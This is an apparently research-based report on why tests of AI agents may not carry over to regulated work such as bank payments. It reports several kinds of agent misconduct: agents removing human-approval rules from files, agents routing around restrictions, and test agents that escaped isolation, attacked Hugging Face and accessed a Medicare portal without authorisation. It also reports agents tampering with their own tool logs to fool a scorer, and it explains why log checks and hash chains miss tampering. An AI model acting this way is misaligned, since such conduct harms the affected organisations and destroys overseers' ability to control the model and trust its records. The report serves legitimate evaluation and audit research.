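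Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 retail and airline tasks. Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. These simulated customers gave details early, stayed polite and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small trial, the researchers described real customers' habits in the simulator's prompt, and its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

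The participants in both studies were playing assigned roles, so real customers may behave differently from them. Neither study included staff who approve an agent's work. A simulated approver might read every line of forty requests and so be more careful than the employee who approved the printer's payment.

Real users are not always the best judges of success. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench had marked as failures to be successful. The researchers take this as evidence that automatic scoring misses much of what users care about, and some of the benchmark's tasks are indeed faulty. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. But a customer sees only the conversation and cannot tell whether the agent changed the right record. The employee at the bank would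 also have called the printer's payment a success. Real users can show whether a simulation is realistic, but for regulated work the evaluator still has to check the system of record and the rules.

### Which results would change the answer

Caban suggests that losses at different stages of an evaluation multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of what matters, the simulation 80% and the grading 75%, only 42% remains. He offers this as a heuristic, and the percentages can't be derived from the studies above. It is still a useful warning against approving an agent just because each part of its test looked reasonably good.

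Evidence that a model will do something harmful carries over better than evidence that it won't. If a model attempts a forbidden payment in a test, a bank knows that this can happen, but a test without an attempt shows only that it didn't happen with that prompt, harness and environment, and perhaps only because the model recognised the test. Some predictions about ordinary behaviour also carry over, as OpenAI's replays of real conversations showed for chat, and the final state of a simple action did so in the lighting trials. Refusals in text, exact failure rates and rankings of models are much less dependable when the setup changes.

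Results on the models of late 2026 could make this assessment more favourable. To check whether what models say carries over to what they do, someone would need to repeat the GAP benchmark with current models and add ordinary requests like the printer's email. If forbidden calls were rare under all three system prompts, and their rates differed by only a few percentage points, a bank could learn much more about its own agent from a developer's test. A repeat should be affordable, since the original experiment cost about $120 in fees.

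The most useful experiment on harnesses would be to run every model in every harness several times and count unauthorised actions as well as completed work. If the safest model in one harness were also the safest in the others, a bank could rely on published comparisons to choose a model, though it would still have to measure that model's failure rate itself.

A bank could test the simulation on real systems by making the same kind of forecast as OpenAI. Before a limited release, it would fix a forecast of how often its agent will pay an unconfirmed account, then check it afterward against the ledger and the phone records. If the forecast were about as accurate as OpenAI's were for chat, that would be strong evidence that the simulation works. Several banks would have to repeat the test, because success at one might depend on how its own ledger reports a payment.

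## Whether safe steps make a safe chain

Even if test results carried over perfectly to the bank, many of them would describe only single steps, such as whether an agent picks the right tool or avoids a forbidden call, and the bank needs to know about whole payments. An agent that does well on single steps can still get a payment wrong in two ways. First, small error rates add up, so an agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step may often make one somewhere in a long chain. Second, some rules apply only to the whole sequence, and a chain can break them even if every step is correct.

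### How errors accumulate

Suppose a chain has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. The chance that it gets the first two right is the chance of getting the first right, multiplied by the chance of getting the second right given that the first was. If errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step does not change the odds at another, both chances are p and the product is p². Continuing in this way for all n steps gives:

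P(no errors in n steps) = pⁿ

If each step is correct 99% of the time, a chain of 50 steps is free of errors about 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, this rises to about 95.1%.

Independence rarely holds, however. Imagine 1,000 runs of a 50-step chain with a 1% error rate at every step, which makes 500 errors in 50,000 steps. The number of runs they spoil depends on how they are spread:

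| How the errors fall | Faulty runs | Flawless runs |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same 10 runs, which go wrong at every step | 10 | 99% |
| Independently | About 395 | About 60.5% |
| Never more than one in the same run | 500 | 50% |

With the same step score, the share of flawless chains can be anywhere from 50% to 99%, but no lower or higher. Each step goes wrong in 10 runs, so at least 10 of the 1,000 runs must contain an error, and the 500 errors can spoil at most 500 runs.

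Real errors probably tend to cluster, because one misread email can affect everything that follows. If so, more chains are flawless than the product rule predicts, but the faulty ones contain more errors and may be harder to repair. Testers can avoid assuming independence by measuring each step's success rate only in runs with no errors so far, then multiplying those rates to get the true share of flawless chains. But this requires running whole chains, so they could simply count the flawless ones instead.

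### When a mistake counts as a failure

A chain can also succeed when some of its steps contain errors. If the bank's agent opens the wrong invoice, notices that the amount doesn't match and finds the right one, the payment is still correct. Suppose the agent makes an error at 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors before they have any effect. The rate of unrepaired errors is then 0.1% per step, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. If the unrepaired errors are independent, 95.1% of 50-step chains have none.

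But the agent can recover only if something reveals the error in time to undo it, which may not happen with a payment to a fraudster. Some rule violations also can't be undone. If the agent pays the printer at 10:00 and someone confirms the new account at 10:15, the money went to the right account, but the bank has still broken its rule.

The same hundred runs could give different failure rates depending on whether evaluators count all mistakes, unrepaired mistakes, wrong final states or broken rules. Evaluators have to decide in advance which of these they are counting.

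### Succeeding every time or at least once

The bank pays suppliers every day, so it needs an agent with a high pass^k, the probability of succeeding in all of k attempts. Pass@k, by contrast, is the probability of succeeding at least once in k attempts. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound and pass^k as a lower bound on performance over repeated attempts. Astra's 99.2% on reverse-engineering problems is a pass@4 score, so each problem required only one success in four attempts.

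To estimate pass^k, testers run each task several times. Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five runs of a payment task. The five runs form ten possible pairs. The failed run belongs to four of them, so both runs succeeded in the other six, and the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. For c successes in n runs, the general formula is:

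pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, which is slightly too high because squaring an estimate from few runs overstates the result on average.

Testers calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, because some tasks are much harder than others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result for GPT-4o on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where the model succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt and 25% of the time on all eight. If every task had had a 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a model's score on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a later version, fell from 81.6% for one attempt to 56.1% for all four. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have fallen to 44%. In both cases the failures were concentrated in particular tasks. A bank can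 find such tasks in testing and give them to staff, which it couldn't do if the failures were random.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. One of their measures of consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. It equals 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time, and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. They keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average.

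### Rules that no single call can break

If a tester scored each step of the supplier payment at 100%, the product rule would give the whole chain a score of 100% too, but the payment breaks both of the bank's rules.

Stricter checks on each call would not solve this. Take the rule on separate duties, and suppose the agent shares the work with a clerk. There are three cases to consider:

- The agent changes the account number and the clerk releases the money, which is allowed.
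- The clerk changes the account number and the agent releases the money, which is allowed.
- The agent does both, which is forbidden.

A check that looks at one call at a time must let the agent change the number, or it would block the first case. It must also let the agent release the money, or it would block the second. The forbidden case consists of exactly those two calls, so the check will allow it too. The bank can prevent this by taking away the agent's right to edit the supplier file, but that also blocks the first case, which the bank's rule permits. This may well be justified for supplier payments, but it is stricter than the rule the bank wrote.

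The rule on independent confirmation has the same structure. The call that releases £48,200 looks identical whether or not anyone has phoned the printer.

Research on agents has found that calls that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an external email, which may leak what it read. They also describe a financial firm that must keep its advisory and trading work separate. If its advisory agent reads confidential deal data and then delegates a task to its trading agent, each agent may stay within its permissions while the two together breach that separation. A check that follows only one agent would not detect the breach.

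### An office that changes step by step

In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) tested whether office agents accept a risky request more readily after a series of ordinary ones. The benchmark has 157 chains, most 4 to 20 turns long. In each, a simulated employee asks an agent to work on files such as access lists, training records and approval rules. The agent can list, read and write files, and its changes persist between turns.

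In one chain, the employee first asks the agent to summarize a company's policy on releasing AI models, then to make a legitimate change to a testing threshold. Next, the employee mentions that a vice-president wants a release by Friday. The employee then makes the risky request, asking the agent to weaken or remove the requirement for human approval. The researchers count a failure only if the file ends up in an unsafe state, whatever the agent writes in its reply. Of the 157 chains, 22 contain no risky request and serve as controls.

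The table shows the results for nine models, each with 155 or 156 judged outcomes. The last column shows how often each model changed a file when the request was harmless.

| Model | Unsafe change after a risky request | File changed after a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 87.2% | 93.5% |
| Devstral 2512 | 50.6% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 81.4% |
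| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.8% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 91.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 65.0% |

Overall, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of 1,403 judged outcomes. In another 278 (about 20%), the agent changed the file but the judge could not decide whether the result was unsafe. The researchers did not count these as failures, so the true rate could be as high as 64%. The rate was highest, at 93.3%, for requests that weakened human control over an AI system. The paper's discussion of policy gives slightly different figures, 42.6% overall and 94.0% for these requests.

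The last column matters because an agent can avoid unsafe changes by doing very little. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex in OpenAI's Codex harness instead of their own, its unsafe rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but it also made hardly any harmless changes.

Boiling the Frog is weaker evidence about whole-sequence rules than its name suggests, because the final request is risky in itself and a check on that one file change could catch it. The benchmark mainly tests whether a model still recognises such a request in the middle of ordinary work. Risky requests in the first turn succeeded less often than later ones, which fits the idea that context makes a model less cautious. But the early and late requests belonged to different chains, so differences between the scenarios could also explain the result. Each model ran each chain only once, which is too few runs to calculate pass^k.

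Bisconti and colleagues conclude from the benchmark that an agent should not have write access to the controls that restrict it, and this lesson still applies to the bank. If the bank keeps its payment rules in a file that the agent can edit, an employee might ask the agent to correct a typo, then raise a limit, and finally delete the line about phoning suppliers.

### Clinical evidence seen but not acted on

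Hospital care involves longer chains, in which a new test result may change what should happen next. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARD, a benchmark built from the records of 40 real cases, 35 of which involved cancer. The cases cover 95 hospital stays and contain 240 checkpoints where someone had to make a clinical decision. At each checkpoint, the model sees only the record available at that time. It has to identify the relevant evidence, describe the patient's state and propose the next actions, among other tasks. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers and a panel of 20 physicians reviewed them.

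The researchers tried 15 models and could score the answers of 12. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls if the model misses items in the reference answer or adds wrong ones. The median model scored 48.4 for finding evidence, 17.7 for the patient's state and 11.8 for next actions.

They also measured how often a model missed or contradicted a conclusion about the patient or a critical action when it had already identified at least one piece of evidence for it. This rate, which they call linked-evidence nonresponse, ranged from 74.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 90.9%.

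The scoring exaggerates this gap somewhat, because the software matched evidence by identification number but had to match conclusions and actions by meaning, which is harder. Three physicians who answered 50 of the checkpoints under the same conditions averaged only 35.0 for next actions, though nine models did clearly worse, averaging 15.8 on the same checkpoints. The models answered each checkpoint without seeing their earlier answers, so this part of WARD measures separate decisions within a long case rather than a continuous chain.

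A second part did test whole chains. Four models each managed ten cases by choosing one action at a time, such as ordering a scan or starting a treatment, usually with a limit of 40 actions. One of the 40 runs reached the end of its case. Technical problems cut 13 runs short, and the other 26 ran out of actions. Across all runs, 11.5% of actions moved the case forward, while 27.7% were taken before a required earlier step.

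The simulated hospital could return only results in the patient's real record, so a reasonable test that the doctors never ordered counted as no progress. The low completion rate therefore does not mean that the models nearly always gave bad care. Still, a set of reference actions completed all ten cases within the limits.

Step scores failed to predict chain scores across the two parts. On the same ten cases, GPT-5.6 Terra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol for next actions at separate checkpoints (26.2 against 22.4). But when the models managed the cases from start to finish, Sol completed more of the required transitions on average (38.1% against 27.9%). With only ten cases, the exact difference is uncertain.

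WARD also comes closer than Boiling the Frog to the problem in the supplier payment, because many of the errors in it are acceptable actions taken at the wrong time. In the one completed run, Sol requested surgery before the required review of the patient's consent. In another run, Terra operated before reading the biopsy report, then read it and incorrectly stated that surgery had followed confirmation of the cancer. Anyone who checked only the diagnosis and the treatment would have missed this.

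### Checks that remember earlier steps

The best reply to all this is that a check does not have to look at one call at a time. Before releasing a payment, the bank's software could do the following:

1. Look up who last changed the payee's account number, and refuse if the same user is now releasing the money.
2. Look for a confirmation recorded after that change, and refuse if there is none.

The argument about the agent and the clerk no longer applies, because the software can now distinguish the forbidden case from the two permitted ones. It needs to store only a few facts about each supplier. It could run in a gateway between the agent and its tools, and it would work as well after 500 steps as after 5.

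Kaptein and colleagues give a general form for such checks. Each rule takes the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes and the current state of the organisation, and returns the probability of a violation. For the rule on separate duties, that probability is always 0 or 1. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path. *SARC* (2026), a similar framework, adds a queue that refers cases to people and takes account of how long an action can still be reversed. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper shows how an organisation could express these rules but not how well they would work in practice.

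This reply works for both of the bank's rules, as long as the record of earlier steps is accurate, but it does not work for every rule. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes that software can enforce a rule during operation only if it can observe the relevant event, the rule is clear enough to apply automatically, and there is time to intervene. For an agent that buys supplies for a company, software can restrict purchases to approved vendors and require approval above a spending limit, but a person still has to judge whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly.

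Rules that require an agent to act are also hard to enforce. A check can refuse a call, but it cannot supply a missing one. If a hospital's agent sees an abnormal result and does nothing, as often happened in WARD, there is no call to refuse. The hospital can set a deadline and alert a nurse if the agent misses it, but somebody has to specify in advance which results need a response.

Other rules apply across many chains. An insurer must not discriminate between groups of customers, but each of its decisions may look defensible on its own. The unfairness shows only when someone compares thousands of decisions the insurer has already made.

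An agent may also get around a rule in a way the rule's author did not foresee, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents to do this. If the check applies only to changed account numbers, an agent that cannot pay the printer's new account might create a second supplier record for the same firm and pay the new account through that record. The bank would do better to forbid the outcome it wants to prevent, which is payment to any unconfirmed account.

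Finally, some events happen outside the software. The check can find an entry stating that someone phoned the printer, but it cannot confirm that the call took place. If the agent can write that entry itself, the check depends on a record written by the system it is supposed to control.

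## Why the records of action chains cannot usually be checked

The doubt about the phone call also applies to the rest of the agent's log. If the printer complained that nobody had paid its invoice, the bank would have to rely on that log to explain what happened.

A record is verifiable if an outsider can check that it is complete and true without trusting whoever wrote it. Agents' records usually don't meet this standard because the harness writes the record of its own work, developers design logs for debugging, several companies each hold part of the chain, and firms discard content to protect privacy and reduce storage costs.

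### The harness writes its own record

Every message between the model and its tools passes through the harness, which makes it a convenient place to keep a log. But an auditor also needs to examine the harness itself. If the harness drops a message, that message is missing from the log as well.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None keeps a record that an outsider can check. Thirteen keep no lasting audit log. The other three keep a log that preserves earlier entries, but the software that runs the agent also writes it.

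The easiest protection to add is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, so editing an old entry breaks the chain unless someone recalculates that entry's hash and every later one. This can show that a log has not changed since the harness wrote it, but not that the entries were true.

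Researchers added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made aider falsify its log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified all 28 false records.

Records can also be incomplete even when nobody tampers with them. The researchers ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, without modifying it. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply. When the model sent several, or sent one with an argument that SWE-agent did not accept, the harness rejected the reply and asked for another, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a separate log outside the harness.

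The refused calls never ran, so these gaps hid attempts rather than effects. Attempts still matter to a bank. If its agent tried to release a payment without approval, was refused and then asked for approval, such a log would leave out the first attempt. The bank might then raise the agent's payment limit because its record looked clean.

Of the 365 records in the study that the researchers had not altered, only 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. Businesses also rely on many other records that they write about themselves, but an auditor who doubts a company's accounts can ask its bank or customers to confirm an entry. Nothing in an agent's log shows whether it is misleading, and there is often no second record to compare it with.

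### How much a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues also tested whether careful reading could make up for the missing second account. They ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, using small code repositories and invented data. The other six came from an existing benchmark of software bugs. The researchers later repeated the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro and, on three of the harnesses, with GPT-5.5.

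Three language models then read the records. Each record came with the output of a failing test from before the run and the changes made to the code by the end, neither of which the harness had written. The models had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, say whether the agent had fixed it, and judge whether anyone had altered the record. They also had to quote the passages that supported their answers, and software checked who had written each passage.

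To study alterations, the researchers copied 115 records and changed each copy by removing, rewriting or inventing one message. They improved their method until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not identify the altered one more often than by chance. The results therefore concern careful changes, and clumsy ones would be easier to notice.

| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations with support beyond the agent's own words | How far the reader overestimated that share | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
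|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 69% | 18 points | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 41% | 55 points | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 48% | 46 points | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | not measured | not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they saw only the final code. But all three models overestimated how much of their evidence came from outside the agent's own words, even though the researchers counted tool output stored by the harness as outside evidence. Between 4% and 15% of the models' quotations did not appear in the material.

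Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. This share was bound to be low because the readers had only two such items, which showed the original fault and the final code but nothing in between. A bank investigating the supplier payment would face a similar gap, because the supplier file and the ledger do not show what happened between the email and the payment.

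Claude was the best at spotting alterations without raising many false alarms, but it still missed half of the alterations. Gemini caught more but also flagged 42% of the clean records. Even Claude's false alarm rate would be a problem at a bank. If 100 of the bank's 10,000 payment records had been altered, Claude would flag 49 of those and 495 of the clean ones at the same rates, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

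Missing messages were especially hard to detect. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful records. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones.

Claude caught invented sentences more easily, but only when asked to check the records. It flagged all 14 when asked whether the records were faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. If an investigator asked a model to summarise the supplier payment, the model could likewise include a phone call that nobody made.

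The study has several limits. Its tasks were all coding work in a sandbox and lasted at most seven minutes, whereas a bank would also have approvals and ledger entries to compare with the log. Language models did most of the auditing of the 16 frameworks, though they had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another developer agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other.

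Human reviewers did not check those verdicts, but they did check 33 verdicts on other properties of the frameworks and agreed with 26, just short of the 80% standard the researchers had set. The frameworks are mostly coding tools with public source code, so the audit leaves out closed products such as Claude Code and whatever a bank's vendor may have built. These limits do not affect the result on hash chains, which follows from what a hash chain checks.

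### Logs built for debugging

Developers usually keep logs to find out why a run failed or to resume one that was interrupted. For those purposes, they don't need refused replies and can safely overwrite old versions of the log. Two of the five harnesses that Dai and colleagues tested rewrote the whole log file at every step. An auditor may need the refused replies and earlier versions that such a log leaves out.

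A log can also gain actions that the agent never took. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this in the archives of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes agents' test scores and the records behind them. The affected runs used τ-bench's airline tasks. The actions entered the records as follows:

1. The agent works on the task, and the software adds each of its actions to a list.
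2. To grade the run, the software resets the database and carries out the correct actions itself, so that it can compare the two results.
3. It does this through the same function that the agent used, which adds the grader's actions to the same list.
4. HAL stores the list as the agent's actions.

Of the 2,334 public airline records, 68% contained actions taken by the grader. In 58 of them, the agent called no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions, so a reader would have concluded that the agent did everything right.

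The extra actions also make replay unreliable. Replay is a natural way to check what an agent did, by carrying out the recorded actions again to see whether they produce the same result. Liu replayed the records whose correct solution had at least two actions, not counting those that end a conversation. Of these records, 70% reproduced the original score when replayed as stored, and 92% did when he first removed the grader's actions.

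Cutting off the end of each record would not fix the problem, because in some runs the harness added a closing message after the grader had finished. Liu could identify the grader's actions in the middle of these records only by comparing the records with lower-level logs of the agent's own tool calls.

The same archives had two other faults. HAL's logging software recorded some model calls at two layers and counted both, so the reported cost was double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. HAL's general-purpose agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so HAL graded only 51% of that agent's runs and stored the rest as failures. Grading all of its runs on the 41 tasks that involved the database raised its accuracy from 30% to 43% and closed a 13-point gap with an agent designed for the benchmark.

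HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors in their own archive and added warnings to the leaderboard in October, but as of 3 November they had not changed the archived records. These were records of tests, so the 68% cannot be used to estimate how often a bank's logs are wrong. But a bank could easily make the same mistake. If a clerk corrected the supplier file through the agent's user account, the log would record her correction as the agent's.

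### Each company holds part of the chain

Even if every log were accurate, the records of the supplier payment would be spread across several companies, and none of them would have a complete set. The table assumes that the bank runs the harness itself and buys its model, email service and payment software from three different vendors.

| Party | What its records could show | What it cannot see |
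|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text sent to the model, including the email, and the model's requests to change the account and release the money | Whether the tools did what the model asked, what was on the approver's screen, or whether anyone phoned |
| Bank | The harness log, the agent's permissions, the approval and calls made from the bank's phones | Messages that the harness dropped, any reasoning that the model provider withholds, and who owns the new account |
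| Email vendor | When the message arrived and which server sent it | What the agent did with it |
| Payment software vendor | Which user account changed the supplier file and released the money, and when | Why the account number changed |
| Bank that received the money | Who holds the new account | Everything that led to the payment |

No single record can show that the £48,200 went to the wrong party because of the email. An investigator would have to match the account number in the email with the one in the supplier file and the ledger. She would also have to check the phone records for the time between the email and the payment, then ask the receiving bank who owns the account. The paying bank can do most of this, but its own conduct is in question.

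Matching the records can be difficult in itself. The model provider may see the agent's steps as separate requests among millions from other customers, and some requests to OpenAI carry no lasting identifier to link them. The payment software records a user account, which doesn't identify the agent if several agents share it. If the companies' clocks are out of sync, it may be unclear whether a confirmation came before or after the payment.

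The model provider's copy can be valuable because the bank cannot edit it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their runs with GPT-5.5, and these matched their own outside log exactly. But the provider sees only what the harness sends. In another experiment, the researchers' software changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the log of messages to the model also contained the false result. Similarly, if a faulty tool wrongly reported to the bank's agent that someone had confirmed the account, the error would appear in both the bank's log and the provider's copy.

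### Content that firms discard

Firms also have good reasons not to keep everything. The printer's email contains names and bank details, an insurer's agent may read medical reports, and a hospital's agent reads patients' charts. A complete log would contain a second copy of some of the organisation's most sensitive data. EU and UK data protection law also limits how much personal data organisations can keep and for how long. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore want any shared format for agents' logs to specify from the start what firms record, how long they keep it and who can read it.

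Storage is a weaker reason, though careless logging can make it expensive. Many harnesses resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), the request at step 50 contains 250,000. Storing all 50 requests in full takes about 6.4 million tokens, roughly 25 times as much as storing each new piece once. A firm can avoid most of this cost by removing the repetition, which loses no content.

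A firm worried about privacy or cost might instead record only that the agent used the tool for editing suppliers, when it did so, and that the call succeeded. That may be enough for debugging, but not for checking the supplier payment, because the record would omit the account number, where the danger was. A record of the employee's approval would not help either if nobody had kept what her screen displayed.

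A firm may also delete records before anyone needs to check them. The printer might wait two months before chasing a late invoice. If the bank deleted detailed logs after 30 days, it would have only the ledger entry by then. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would probably not apply to this payment. Srikumar and Nguyen give no figures for how often firms discard such content, so this explanation is inferred from firms' incentives rather than from measurements.

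### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

Two incidents in 2026 involved far larger records than the supplier payment did. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the agents was deployed. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model, with its cybersecurity filters turned off for the test.

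OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned. They could question staff and request data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model.

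OpenAI gave the researchers 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Nobody could read all this in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis. This used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

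OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the message board. To check how much was still missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

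The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them, and checked the results against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' environments had been reset during the runs.

In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had tampered with the record of their tool calls. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests of the method, but more careful tampering would have been harder to find. According to their reasoning, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. An agent can therefore corrupt a record even when the harness is working as its developers intended.

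The AI analysts were another source of error. One overlooked a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. The model used for the analysis had also taken part in the attack, so the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them, though they found no specific case of this.

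The researchers could not rule out that some agents had erased all traces of their activity, and they do not know why many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. OpenAI had also limited what they could examine. Fortune (2026) reported that the permitted scope covered roughly the week of the breach and excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. How the behaviour arose in training was also out of scope.

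OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited quotations of raw reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has said a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

### Reconstructing the Medicare breach

The other incident took place in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. This agent was also being tested. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, it was looking up public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the model was unreleased.

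Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, with all dates in Australian time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident, after a review covering billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tips from the public |
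| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 18 September | They are still checking their logs to see whether the agent did only what OpenAI had reported |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the incident and 83 to report it. It told the government it had spent the time between discovery and notification validating and investigating the facts. At a hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

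Here the records were split between OpenAI, which could see what its agent had tried to do, and Services Australia, which had the logs of what had reached its server. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Once the agency knew where to look, it could check OpenAI's account against its own logs.

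The known extent of the activity also grew over time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that in September the government knew of activity on four government websites and believed that the agent had obtained only public information from three of them. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five. It said its review had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. The strength of that finding depends on whether the logs would have shown such access.

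By then OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, in a review that went back to November 2025. The supplier payment would be much easier to reconstruct, since it has five steps and the bank knows which invoice to look for. But OpenAI could search for incidents months later only because it had kept the data. If the email had been deleted and the bank had stored only the names of the tools its agent used, the bank could not determine where the new account number came from.

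## What would make a record checkable

Keeping the data would let the bank look for an answer, but an outsider would also need a reason to believe what the bank found. Whether the record provides one depends on five properties, and a record can have some of them without the others.

| Property | What it means for the supplier payment | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since writing | Nobody edited or removed an entry afterwards | Codes that reveal edits, with a copy of the latest code outside the bank |
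| Complete | The record includes every request, refusal, approval and effect | A second account of the same events, or a single route that every action must take |
| True | Each entry matches what happened, including any phone call | Evidence from someone other than the author of the entry |
| Tied to an authority | Each action points to the person and the rule that allowed it | A signed statement of what the agent may do, and a decision on each action |
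| Replayable | An investigator can repeat the decisions and get the same results | The email, tool results, policy and software versions of that morning |

### Three entries in a hash chain

Suppose the harness's log of the payment has three entries, linked in a hash chain. Each entry's code is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where H is the hash function, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's code, eᵢ is the entry and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The codes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

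| Entry | What the hash covers | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent changes the printer's account number | Entry 1 | 4f2 |
| 2. Employee approves £48,200 | 4f2 and entry 2 | b90 |
| 3. Agent releases £48,200 | b90 and entry 3 | 7d5 |

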